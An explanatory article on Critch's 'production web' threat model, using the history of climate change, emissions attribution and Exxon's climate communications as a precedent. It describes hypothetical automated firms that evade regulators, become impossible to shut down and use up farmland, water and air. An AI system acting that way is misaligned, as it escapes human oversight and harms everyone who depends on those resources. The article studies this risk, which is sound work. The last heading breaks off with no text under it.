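# Climate change as a precedent for AI-run economies making Earth uninhabitable

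## The AI scenario that climate change is used to support

Climate change is the warming of the Earth's surface and the resulting shifts in rainfall, sea level and weather. Its main cause is the burning of coal, oil and gas. Firms, households and governments burn these fuels to generate electricity, make steel or get to work, and the warming is an unintended by-product that scientists have warned about for decades. Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) see this as a precedent for a future they fear, in which an AI-run economy gradually destroys the conditions people need to stay alive. In such an economy, AI systems would make most production decisions and do most of the work across many competing firms or states. The harm would happen without anyone planning it and without any single machine seizing power.

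Sunlight passes through the air and heats the ground and the sea, which give off the heat as infrared radiation. Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up almost all of the air, let that radiation through. Carbon dioxide, methane and water vapour absorb it and radiate it in all directions, including back down. When people add carbon dioxide, the heat that escapes to space leaves from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The planet then takes in more energy than it gives off, and it warms until the two balance again. Much of the added carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the warming depends roughly on total emissions to date, and a tonne from one country causes as much warming as a tonne from any other.

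Economists call this kind of harm an externality, which is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who choose it. Suppose a thousand households in a valley town each save $100 a winter by burning wood instead of buying cleaner heat, and the smoke from each stove does $300 of damage to people's lungs, spread evenly over the town. A household that burns wood saves $100 and bears only 30 cents of the harm from its own stove, so it burns wood. The rest of the harm is an externality. If every household does the same, each saves $100 and suffers $300 of harm.

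An agreement to switch would leave everybody $200 better off, but a household that goes on burning after the others have stopped still keeps its $100 and gets clean air too. This is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. If the smoke then gets so thick that nobody can live in the valley, the town has suffered habitability loss, a change in air, water, temperature or land that leaves some or all of Earth unable to support human life. But all the stove owners breathe the air, so even the free riders have a reason to want the agreement.

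### The production web

The best-known version of the AI scenario is a story in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). Critch is an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. "Multipolar" describes a world with many AI-equipped powers instead of one.

The scenario begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into "management assistant" software, which analyzes a firm's cash flow, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff almost unaided. It spreads through nearly every industry, and firms that decline to use it fall behind.

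The most automated firms also strike deals fastest, so they come to trade with one another. A small economy forms among companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. These companies supply one another and can operate without any human input. Critch calls this economy the production web. One of the companies develops an "engineer assistant" that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers at these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

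At this stage most people are better off because goods are plentiful and very cheap, but oversight is already failing. The firms drop human-run banks as too slow and settle their accounts in digital currencies, leaving regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Courts offer little help because antitrust cases depend on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Each firm's real objective is encoded in a large network of trained parameters that nobody can read, and "maximising production" is only a loose description of it.

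People eventually agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term survival. By then the facilities are so widespread, well defended and essential to meeting basic needs that nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer have a reason to keep people content, and they gradually use up or destroy resources that humans need but machines do not. Critch lists farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

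The scenario involves "no takeover" only in the sense that no AI system stages a coup. By its late stage, there are defended installations that people cannot switch off, and people have lost control as completely as they would have in a coup.

### An outcome that does not depend on who acts

Critch then gives three variations of the story. In the second version, the software automates engineers' work first and managers' work later. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the automated firms, their economies boom, and the stricter countries either follow or become less important. The fourth version is much faster, and by the second year software organisations that trade in a new digital currency are covering the Earth with self-copying factories. All four versions end with the same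 depleted land, water and air.

Critch uses the repetition to introduce what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process. Such a process is robust in that it continues when something disturbs one of its participants, and agent-agnostic in that it matters little which participant performs which step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the stray catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but others can take their place without changing where everyone ends up. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go to the restaurant than to persuade one member.

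In the production web, competition keeps the process moving in the same direction, whichever job or institution is automated first. Critch describes it as a control loop in which firms that produce faster and more cheaply grow and slower ones disappear. Making one company's AI system safe, or closing that company, therefore leaves a gap that a competitor fills. Critch gives two explanations of the final disaster. One is that many actors each played a part, and the other is that competitive pressure caused it. He treats them as compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe the same body. The first suggests giving every actor a strong preference against harming people. The second suggests easing the competition itself, and Critch thinks both remedies are probably necessary. He adds that such processes can also be good, and gives the example of a market-like competition among providers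 of AI regulation.

Later reader reviews of the post raise two objections. One reviewer, who admires the post, thinks its stories are too confident about efficiency, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. Another thinks that most of the danger comes from AI systems with goals of their own, and that the post draws attention away from them. The second objection is about which risk is larger and does not rule out the production web. The first is more serious, because if firms can resist automation for decades, the control loop is weak and regulators have time to catch up. History can help measure how hard competition pushes firms and how much slack they have.

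### Diffusion of responsibility

Two years later the story reappeared in *TASRA*, a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI, in which Critch and Russell (2023) classify harms by accountability. (Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley.) The first question in their decision tree is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, the harm falls under what they call diffusion of responsibility. The other five categories depend on what a unified creator expected or intended: effects bigger than planned, effects worse than planned, wilful indifference, weaponization by criminals, and weaponization by states.

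Critch and Russell's real-world example of diffused responsibility is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell doubt that this will always be possible as AI grows more capable and widespread.

Climate change fits the category awkwardly. In the tree, a creator's knowledge of the harm matters only if the creator is unified, so an industry of many firms that all foresee the harm is classified the same way as one whose firms foresee nothing. Yet Critch and Russell list pollution and resource depletion under wilful indifference, where a creator knowingly lets the damage happen for profit. Greenhouse emissions have features of both categories, because no single emitter is responsible for the total and many have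 long known what they add to it. David Krueger, an AI researcher, makes a related point in the discussion under Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He writes, "A known side-effect is not an accident", and argues that incentives which push everyone towards less caution deserve attention in their own right.

The 2023 version of the production web changes the ending. To the lost farmland, water and oxygen it adds that "climate conditions are compromised at an alarming rate", a phrase with no counterpart in the 2021 post. It also leaves the outcome open. Humanity has to decide when and how to shut the companies down by physical means. At best the shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine; at worst it brings war with the automated firms, or people die out before they can organise a defence. Critch and Russell then reduce the story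 to four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is useful and good for the people who use it.
2. Competition pushes institutions to hand control to AI systems little by little, because automated firms work faster and prefer to deal with other automated firms.
3. People fail to agree on when to slow the process down or stop it, and by how much.
4. The automated firms close the loop of production and consumption among themselves. Neither their output nor their sales now depend on human well-being, and they become harmful.

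The first three steps have counterparts in the history of the fossil fuel industry, which Critch and Russell mention as one that people built and now struggle to regulate. Coal and oil spread because they were useful, competition rewarded whoever burned them most cheaply, and people have been slow to agree to stop. The fourth step has no counterpart, because oil companies sell to and employ people, and their directors breathe the same air as everyone else.

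*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument about that missing dependence. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to influence the economy, the state or their own conditions of life. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people tolerably well largely because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could remove that need and the protection it gave people. They describe how this could ruin people without poisoning the air. AI systems would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until ordinary necessities became unaffordable, even in an economy that looked rich. The production web would instead remove the physical supply of those necessities.

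Critch's account has changed in a way that matters for the comparison with climate. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, expects the gradual route to run through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three, and now gives human choice a larger part in it. He predicts that between 1 and 10 per cent of people will knowingly tolerate an economy that squeezes humans out, some from short-sightedness or self-interest and others because they think machines ought to replace humanity. This scenario is closer to the record of an industry in which some of the people in charge understood the damage and carried on than to a disaster that nobody wants.

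### What a precedent can show

No economy has ever run without people, so there is no record of how often such an economy destroys its surroundings. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) observes that data on unprecedented risks are scarce and that such risks are hard to quantify. People who take the scenario seriously therefore argue partly by analogy. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, which happens as one sudden event, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. She compares the accumulative kind to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a serious problem. The harms in her own scenario are things like manipulation, surveillance and economic upheaval, so she draws on climate change for the pattern of accumulation and very little for the harms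 themselves.

Nick Bostrom (2019), also a philosopher, had already described the same pattern as a general category in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asks which technologies would devastate civilisation in a world with limited policing, weak global governance and many self-interested actors. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. In one of his types, many actors each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. He labels this type "worse global warming" because the example requires more severe warming than is really occurring.

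Climate change shows that separate actors, each with an ordinary reason for what it does, can alter a condition of life for the whole planet and keep doing so after scientists have told them. This weakens the objection that the production web is absurd because people would surely stop in time. Climate change also provides some evidence of how well treaties, taxes, lawsuits and cheaper substitutes slow this kind of harm, because people have tried all of them on greenhouse gases and the results are on record. That is enough to help researchers decide what to study. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) compares such work to the way NASA prepares a space mission, in which engineers examine failures that are plausible enough to be worth preventing without first proving that any of them will occur.

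Climate change cannot show how likely the AI scenario is. Critch puts the chance of extinction by the gradual route at about 50 per cent, on top of roughly 35 per cent for an early loss of control over AI. Those figures are his personal judgement, and nothing in the climate record could confirm or refute them. Climate change is also only one case, and people chose it because it resembles the scenario. Other shared harms turned out differently, and a count of precedents would have to include them. Critch and Russell themselves mention lead in food, which can slowly damage the mental health of a whole population in doses too small for any one person to notice, but which regulators brought under control.

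Evidence for one step in a scenario also does not establish the others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each transition on the way to catastrophe needs its own argument, and that extinction needs a separate one. People live in many different environments and adapt, so a case for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. Even if the history of fossil fuels supports the first three of Critch and Russell's steps, it does not show that the fourth would follow or that no one would survive it.

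*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, presents the same history as an encouraging success, in which decades of science, campaigning and invention brought the end of growth in fossil fuel use within sight. It also acknowledges that AI will probably move faster than the climate, and that safe AI systems may never be cheaper than unsafe ones, whereas clean energy eventually won on price. So even on this hopeful reading, it is unclear whether what helped with emissions would also help with AI.

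Specific cases of harm can be compared with the AI scenario by asking four questions. The first is who knew about the harm, and when, because in the production web scenario understanding the danger does not stop it. The second is who was harmed, and in particular whether they had little power over those who caused the harm, because an AI-run economy could put all of humanity in that position. The third is what, if anything, slowed the harm, and the fourth is whether the same check would exist in an AI-run economy. For example, a boycott works only on a firm that needs customers, and a strike only on one that needs workers.

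## How many small emissions changed the atmosphere while scientists warned

Scientists worked out that carbon dioxide could warm the planet long before anyone thought of this as a warning. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages, and in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896) he calculated by hand, for each band of latitude, how the temperature of the ground would change with the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. He found that doubling the amount would warm the ground by 5 to 6 °C. In a popular book of 1908, he looked forward to milder weather and better harvests.

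In 1938 the English steam engineer Guy Callendar argued in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* that the warming had begun. He estimated that people had added about 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years and that three quarters of it had stayed there. He calculated that this was warming the world by 0.003 °C a year, while records from 200 weather stations showed a rise of 0.005 °C a year. He thought the warming would help northern farmers and hold off the next ice age. Because he assumed that fuel use would stay roughly level, he expected only a few tenths of a degree of warming by the twenty-first century. He looked wrong for a generation, as temperatures stayed flat or dipped from the 1940s to the 1970s, partly because burning fuel also produced sulphur particles that reflected sunlight.

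Many scientists also assumed that the sea would absorb most of the extra carbon dioxide. In 1958 Charles David Keeling, an American chemist, began measuring the gas in the air on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii far from factories and forests. Within a few years his readings settled the question by showing that the concentration was clearly rising. It rose by about 0.8 parts per million (ppm) a year in the 1960s, and it now rises about three times as fast.

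President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers told the US government in a 1965 report that carbon dioxide might noticeably change the climate by 2000. Keeling helped write the report's climate section. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney compared the available climate models and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3 °C of warming, give or take 1.5. The panel added that the oceans could delay the visible warming by decades, so a government that waited for proof might act too late. In 1988 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent sure the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report in 1990. The IPCC is the United Nations body in which scientists review the research and governments approve the summary line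 by line.

| Warning | CO2 in the air (ppm) | Fossil CO2 that year (billion tonnes) | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | 295 | 1.5 | 5 to 6 °C for a doubling | Too high: the best estimate is now 3 °C |
| Callendar, 1938 | 310 | 4 | 0.003 °C a year | Too low, mainly because emissions grew |
| Keeling, 1958 | 315 | 8.5 | None: he measured | The yearly average has risen every year since |
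| Johnson's advisers, 1965 | 320 | 11 | 25% more CO2 by 2000, and 0.6 to 4 °C of warming | 15% more CO2, about 0.5 °C |
| Charney, 1979 | 337 | 20 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C for a doubling | The likely range is now 2.5 to 4 °C |
| Hansen, 1988 | 352 | 22 | A little under 0.3 °C a decade (middle scenario) | About 0.2 °C a decade |
| IPCC, 1990 | 354 | 23 | 0.3 °C a decade if nothing changed | About 0.2 °C a decade |

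The last two forecasts predicted too much warming, largely because Hansen and the IPCC expected people to emit more greenhouse gas than they did. Hansen's model also somewhat overestimated how much warming the gas would cause. When researchers put the real emissions into these old models, the results come much closer to the measured temperatures. So the physics was good enough to act on by 1979 at the latest, and the hard part was predicting how much people would emit.

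People burned more fossil fuel. Roughly four-fifths of all fossil carbon dioxide emissions have come since Johnson's advisers wrote their report, and more than half since 1990. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Major Carbon Producers Drive Sea Level Rise and Climate Injustice* describes a model of a world that began phasing out fossil fuels in 1950. In that world, the average temperature between 1990 and 2020 is 0.41 to 0.66 °C above the pre-industrial level, compared with about 0.85 °C in reality.

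The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects that atmospheric carbon dioxide will average 427.7 ppm in 2026, 54 per cent above the pre-industrial level. Fossil emissions should fall by 0.4 per cent to 38.2 billion tonnes. In Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), Zeke Hausfather and Pierre Friedlingstein attribute the decline largely to the Iran conflict and the closure of the strait of Hormuz, which cut oil use, but they cannot yet rule out a slight rise. Peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia have raised emissions from land, so total emissions will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes. Warming since the late nineteenth century was about 1.3 °C in 2023 and is now close to 1.4 °C.

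### What one tonne does

Warming depends on total emissions and very little on their timing. This is surprising because the climate responds slowly, so one might expect a sudden burst of emissions to have a different effect from the same amount released gradually.

The explanation lies mostly in the sea, which absorbs both carbon and heat. If people emit quickly, the sea has less time to absorb the carbon, so more of it stays in the air and traps heat. But the deep water also lags further behind the surface in temperature, so it draws heat down faster. *The oceanic origin of path-independent carbon budgets* (MacDougall, 2017) shows that these two effects on warming nearly cancel. In one test, MacDougall disconnected the carbon dioxide in a climate model from the oceans and plants that normally absorb it. The amount that people could emit before reaching 2 °C then differed by 17 per cent between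 a slow rise and a fast one, compared with 0.3 per cent when the carbon cycle was connected. MacDougall found no deep reason for the match and calls it a coincidence peculiar to carbon dioxide.

Warming rises nearly in a straight line with total carbon dioxide emissions because two effects roughly offset each other. Each extra tonne traps a little less heat than the one before, because the gas already in the air absorbs much of the radiation that the added gas could absorb. But as the sea warms, it also becomes less effective at carrying heat away from the surface.

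The warming is therefore a constant multiplied by total emissions. The IPCC's best estimate of the constant, which *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions* uses to divide up responsibility among countries, is 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. For one tonne:

0.45 °C ÷ 10¹² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C

The likely range is about 0.27 to 0.63 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, and a model's value depends on what it includes. In *Role of Earth system processes*, adding the interaction between wildfires and vegetation raised one model's value by 14.6 per cent. The results below are therefore accurate to about one significant digit.

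A petrol car that covers 200,000 kilometres at 8 litres per 100 kilometres burns 16,000 litres of fuel, and each litre produces about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Over its life, the car emits 37 tonnes, which warms the planet by 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ °C. Warming the planet by a tenth of a degree would take six billion such cars.

The best source for an oil company's emissions is Carbon Majors, a database that traces emissions to whoever extracted the fuel or made the cement. It attributes 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide up to 2023 to ExxonMobil, or about 0.02 °C of warming, and 66 billion tonnes to Saudi Aramco, or 0.03 °C.

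The United States has emitted about 430 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since the industrial revolution, enough to cause 0.19 °C of warming. China now produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil emissions, about 12 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, it adds a tenth of a degree of warming every 18 years.

These results overlap, so adding them together would count some emissions more than once. If an American driver runs a car on ExxonMobil's petrol, the same 37 tonnes count towards the car, the company and the country. Nearly 90 per cent of the emissions in Carbon Majors come from customers burning what the producers sold, and the rest come from the producers' own operations. The figures show how much warming is linked to each car, company and country, but they don't settle how to divide the blame.

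Warming also stays close to its peak for centuries after emissions stop. *Las emisiones pasadas de los 178 mayores productores de petróleo, gas, carbón* (Villellas, 2026) describes research finding that the past emissions of 178 large producers will still be adding between 0.31 and 0.45 °C in the year 2500. A town can clear its air within days by giving up its wood stoves, but people who wait to see how bad climate change gets cannot quickly reverse it by ending emissions.

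### How many actors are there?

People often describe climate change as the work of countless uncoordinated actors who intend no harm. The production web scenario depends on something similar being possible, so it matters how much of that description is true.

Countless people burn fossil fuels, and even the wealthy among them are numerous. *Two-thirds of global warming since 1990 caused by world's 'wealthiest 10%'* (Tandon, 2025) reports an estimate that the wealthiest tenth of humanity caused 65 per cent of the warming between 1990 and 2020. That tenth is about 800 million people.

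Emissions are less dispersed when counted by producer. In the newest Carbon Majors figures, 32 companies were behind half of all fossil emissions, down from 38 five years earlier, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. States own 16 of the 20 largest. The top five are all state-controlled (Saudi Aramco, Coal India, China's CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Russia's Gazprom) and together account for 18 per cent. The five largest investor-owned companies, including ExxonMobil and Shell, account for 5.5 per cent. Emissions are also concentrated under a few governments. China, the United States, India, the European Union, Russia and Indonesia produced 62 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2025, according to Pollution Online's *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions In 2025* (2026).

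The headline about 32 companies can mislead. Over the whole industrial era, the largest "producers" in the database are the former Soviet Union and China's coal sector before 2004, which were entire national industries. No single company comes close to controlling the outcome. Saudi Aramco, the biggest, accounted for 4.5 per cent of emissions in 2023, and if it had closed, other producers would have had good reason to pump more. That year, the investor-owned companies' emissions fell by 139 million tonnes while the state-owned companies' emissions rose by 391 million. Much of the increase probably came from Asian coal, so the state-owned companies were not simply replacing what the others had stopped producing, but the pattern is what we would expect if Critch is right that a producer who leaves makes room for another.

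Many oil producers coordinate their output. Five oil-exporting states founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960, and since 1982 its members have agreed limits on output to keep the price up. Members often exceed their limits, but the group can act quickly. When demand collapsed during the pandemic in April 2020, OPEC and its partners agreed within weeks to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, about a tenth of world supply. Nobody has organised such a large and rapid cut to protect the climate.

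OPEC has probably lowered emissions by raising oil prices, since people buy less oil when it is expensive, although high prices also encouraged drilling elsewhere and some switching to coal. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1974 that a monopolist is the conservationist's friend. Similarly, in an AI-run economy, a cartel of automated firms might use up fresh water or farmland more slowly than a thousand rivals would, because each rival would have to take its share before the others did.

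Major producers have also coordinated to protect their market when it was profitable. At the 2025 UN climate summit in Brazil, more than 80 countries backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the states that opposed it control 17 of the 20 largest emitters.

### Intending harm and foreseeing it

Almost nobody has intended the harm from climate change. People who intend a result adjust their actions to bring it about, whereas people who merely foresee it would be content for it never to happen. An army that poisons a well to make people ill will add more poison if nobody falls ill. But if scientists announced tomorrow that carbon dioxide was harmless, every oil company and driver would be delighted and carry on as before. The nearest to an exception is the German chemist Walther Nernst, who reportedly suggested setting fire to worthless coal seams to warm the Earth, but he thought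 the warmth would be pleasant.

People came to foresee the harm from emissions in stages. Arrhenius and Callendar foresaw warming but not the damage it would do. President Johnson's advisers wrote in 1965 that man was "unwittingly conducting a vast geophysical experiment", and their report made the US government aware of it. By the late 1970s, oil companies had their own researchers studying the subject. After 1990 no government could plead ignorance, because governments themselves had approved the IPCC's summary. More than half of fossil emissions have come since then, while leaders knew what the fuel was doing. The law often treats people who knowingly cause harm as culpable, even if the harm was not their aim. For example, a factory owner who knowingly lets poison run into a river is not excused because he only wanted to make paint.

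Individual emitters have a better excuse, because the planet would not be noticeably different without any one of them. The 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ °C of warming from a car is far too small to measure, and even ExxonMobil's 0.02 °C is less than the ordinary variation from one year to the next. But a small share of a very large harm can still matter. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage, counting everyone it affects over the following centuries. At that rate the car does about $7,000 of damage, spread across so many people that no victim could trace it to the driver.

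Researchers can now trace part of the damage to individual fossil fuel and cement producers. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) simulated the climate with and without the emissions of each of 180 producers. They attribute 0.67 °C of the 1.30 °C of warming by 2023 to the whole group, and 0.33 °C to the 14 largest. They then examined 213 heatwaves since 2000 and found that climate change had made every one hotter and more likely. The producers' emissions accounted for about half of the extra heat.

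They report that the emissions of even the smallest producer, a Russian coal company called Elgaugol, were enough to make 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in the pre-industrial climate. Those heatwaves had almost no chance of happening in that climate, so even a small increase in probability made them many times more likely. The effect on temperature is a better measure of each producer's contribution, and by that measure the 14 largest producers contributed about as much as the other 166 combined.

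An AI system trained never to aim at hurting people could still run a factory that slowly uses up the oxygen in the air, because the harm would be a side effect. A stricter rule against any action that measurably harms someone would also fail, since the emissions from any single car would have passed it. An adequate rule would have to make each system count its own small share of a foreseeable harm, and it would have to bind every competitor.

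### Who could stop an AI-run economy?

Whether an AI-run economy would have many actors or few depends on what one counts. Automated companies could be as numerous as today's firms but run on copies of a handful of AI models. Those models depend on advanced chips, whose supply is far more concentrated than that of oil. One Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips themselves. No oil producer has ever held a comparable position. At least as a physical matter, a few governments acting together could halt the spread of AI today more easily than the burning of oil.

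The fossil fuel record suggests two reasons to doubt that they would. The first is state ownership. An industry concentrated in a few firms is easier to find and shut down, but when the state owns those firms, the government that could close the wells also depends on their revenue. If automated firms paid for most public spending or belonged to the state, their regulators would be in the same position as the Saudi government is with Aramco.

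Governments may also have less time to control AI than they had to control fossil fuels. Coal mines and oil fields are limited in number and stay where they are, so governments could still close them decades after Keeling's first readings. Software is easy to copy, and nobody can recall a capable model once it has been published. In Critch's story, the automated firms also learn to build almost anything, presumably including their own chips, which would remove the bottleneck at ASML and TSMC. A coalition would have to use that bottleneck before then, while AI was still making most people richer and the damage was mostly a forecast. The closest equivalent in the climate record is 1965, when the United States government had a sound forecast and four-fifths of the emissions were still to come.

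## What oil companies knew and what they told the public

The oil industry learned of that forecast within days of the advisers' report, which came out in November 1965. Frank Ikard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, the trade association for US oil and gas companies, described the forecast at the institute's annual meeting.

In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller told an oil industry conference in New York that 10 per cent more carbon dioxide in the air would be enough to melt the icecap and submerge the city. Carbon dioxide has since risen by about 35 per cent without submerging New York. Later warnings were more careful. In 1968 scientists hired by the American Petroleum Institute to review air pollution reported that the damage from carbon dioxide could be severe. In 1980 the Stanford researcher John Laurmann told an institute task force to expect 1 °C of warming by 2005, which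 people would barely notice, 2.5 °C by 2038, with major economic consequences, and 5 °C by 2067, with catastrophic effects worldwide. He assumed that fossil fuel use would keep growing by 3 per cent a year, but it has grown more slowly.

Exxon also investigated the problem itself. In July 1977 James Black, a senior company scientist, told Exxon's top executives that scientists generally agreed burning fossil fuels was the most likely way for people to change the climate. One of his graphs showed the Earth becoming hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. From 1979 to 1982 the company ran instruments aboard a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, to measure how much carbon dioxide the sea absorbs. Its scientists then turned to computer models, most of which they developed with academics.

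*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) quotes a 1982 briefing for Exxon managers. In it, Exxon staff estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.3 to 3.1 °C. They mentioned "potentially catastrophic events", such as the melting of Antarctic ice, which could raise the sea by five metres and flood Florida and Washington. They also wrote that nobody yet had unambiguous evidence that the Earth was warming, or was likely to detect a trend before 1995. University scientists were then giving much the same mixture of warning and caution.

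### Scoring Exxon's forecasts

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), historians of science Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes and climate physicist Stefan Rahmstorf checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers for any that projected future temperatures and gave the carbon dioxide levels behind them. Seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003 did so, and together they contained 16 projections. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, and had taken the other four from outside researchers.

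The three researchers digitised the graphs and fitted a straight line to each projection, from its year of publication to 2019 or its last year, whichever came first. They then compared the line's slope with the slope of the measured temperatures. A projection passed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes included zero.

A good model can fail this test if its users guess future emissions wrongly. A second test therefore compares warming with radiative forcing, the extra heat that the added gas traps, in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide, the researchers used the standard formula

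forcing = 5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration)

which gives 5.35 × 0.693 = 3.7 watts per square metre for a doubling.

Ten of the 16 projections, or 63 per cent, passed the first test. Some were high and low versions of the same forecast. Counting each set once leaves 12 forecasts, of which 10, or 83 per cent, passed. By either count, 75 per cent passed the second test. The often-quoted range of 63 to 83 per cent reflects different ways of counting and testing the same small set of forecasts.

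Exxon's projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04. Eighteen academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19 °C, give or take 0.03. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of assuming no warming. If a model predicts 1.0 °C of warming and the world warms by 0.8 °C, the model is off by 0.2 °C and the assumption of no warming is off by 0.8 °C, so the score is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 75 per cent. Exxon's projections scored 67 per cent on average, and the academic and government projections scored 69.

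The company's scientists were also right about when the warming would become detectable. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced a detectable human influence in 1995. Between 1982 and 2005, the company's scientists estimated that people could emit about 920 to 2,620 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide after 2015 while keeping warming below 2 °C, compared with 1,620 to 2,390 billion in recent calculations.

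A forecast with wide error bars passes these tests more easily than a precise one, and two of the three forecasts without error bars failed the first test. Five of the 12 documents were published papers. So Exxon's managers had the same forecast as the rest of the field, not a better one kept secret. None of their scientists ever suggested that the warming would not happen.

### The newspaper campaign

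In 1988, the year Hansen testified to the Senate, an internal Exxon memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Mobil, which merged with Exxon in 1999, was already buying space on the opinion page of the *New York Times*. According to The Intercept (2019), these "advertorials" were quarter-page advertisements in the style of the paper's own essays. They ran every Thursday under titles such as "Apocalypse no" and "Reset the alarm". One from 1997 began, "Let's face it: The science of climate change is too uncertain", and urged governments not to rush into a decision at Kyoto, where they were about to negotiate a treaty to cut rich countries' emissions.

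Supran and Oreskes compared what the companies wrote for different readers. They collected 187 documents from 1977 to 2014 and judged whether each acknowledged that global warming is real and caused by people. The percentages below count only documents that took a position.

| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
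| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications and speeches | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed only doubt. Two others mixed doubt with acknowledgement.

The figure for internal documents depends on which doubts the researchers counted. They did not count doubts about whether the Earth was warming in documents up to 1990, or doubts about the human cause in documents up to 1995, because the IPCC reached its own conclusions on those questions in those years. If those doubts are counted, only 17 per cent of the internal documents plainly acknowledge human-caused warming, while 61 per cent combine acknowledgement with doubt. Almost all the internal documents also date from before 1990, and most of the advertorials expressing doubt appeared later, so the comparison is mainly between earlier private statements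 and later public ones, rather than statements made at the same time.

The published papers are better evidence, because ExxonMobil's advertisements contradicted its own scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Haroon Kheshgi, its principal climate scientist, contributed to the IPCC chapter that reported a "discernible human influence on global climate" in 1995. In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. An advertorial that year used a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea to suggest that recent warming might be natural. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who produced the data, called this use of it "very misleading".

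Oil, coal, car and chemical companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. In 1995 a Mobil scientist helped write a primer for its members, which concluded that climate sceptics' arguments were unconvincing. The coalition's leaders had that passage removed before distributing the primer. The next year the coalition accused the lead author of the IPCC chapter Kheshgi had worked on of improperly altering its text.

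In April 1998 the *New York Times* reported that a group including Exxon, Chevron and the American Petroleum Institute had drafted a plan to recruit and train scientists to raise doubts in the press. The plan defined victory as the point when average citizens and the media recognised "uncertainties in climate science". Industry officials replied that their organisations had not approved it. Even if nobody carried it out in full, the plan shows that the group measured success by what the public believed rather than by research findings.

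### How manufactured doubt works, and whether it caused delay

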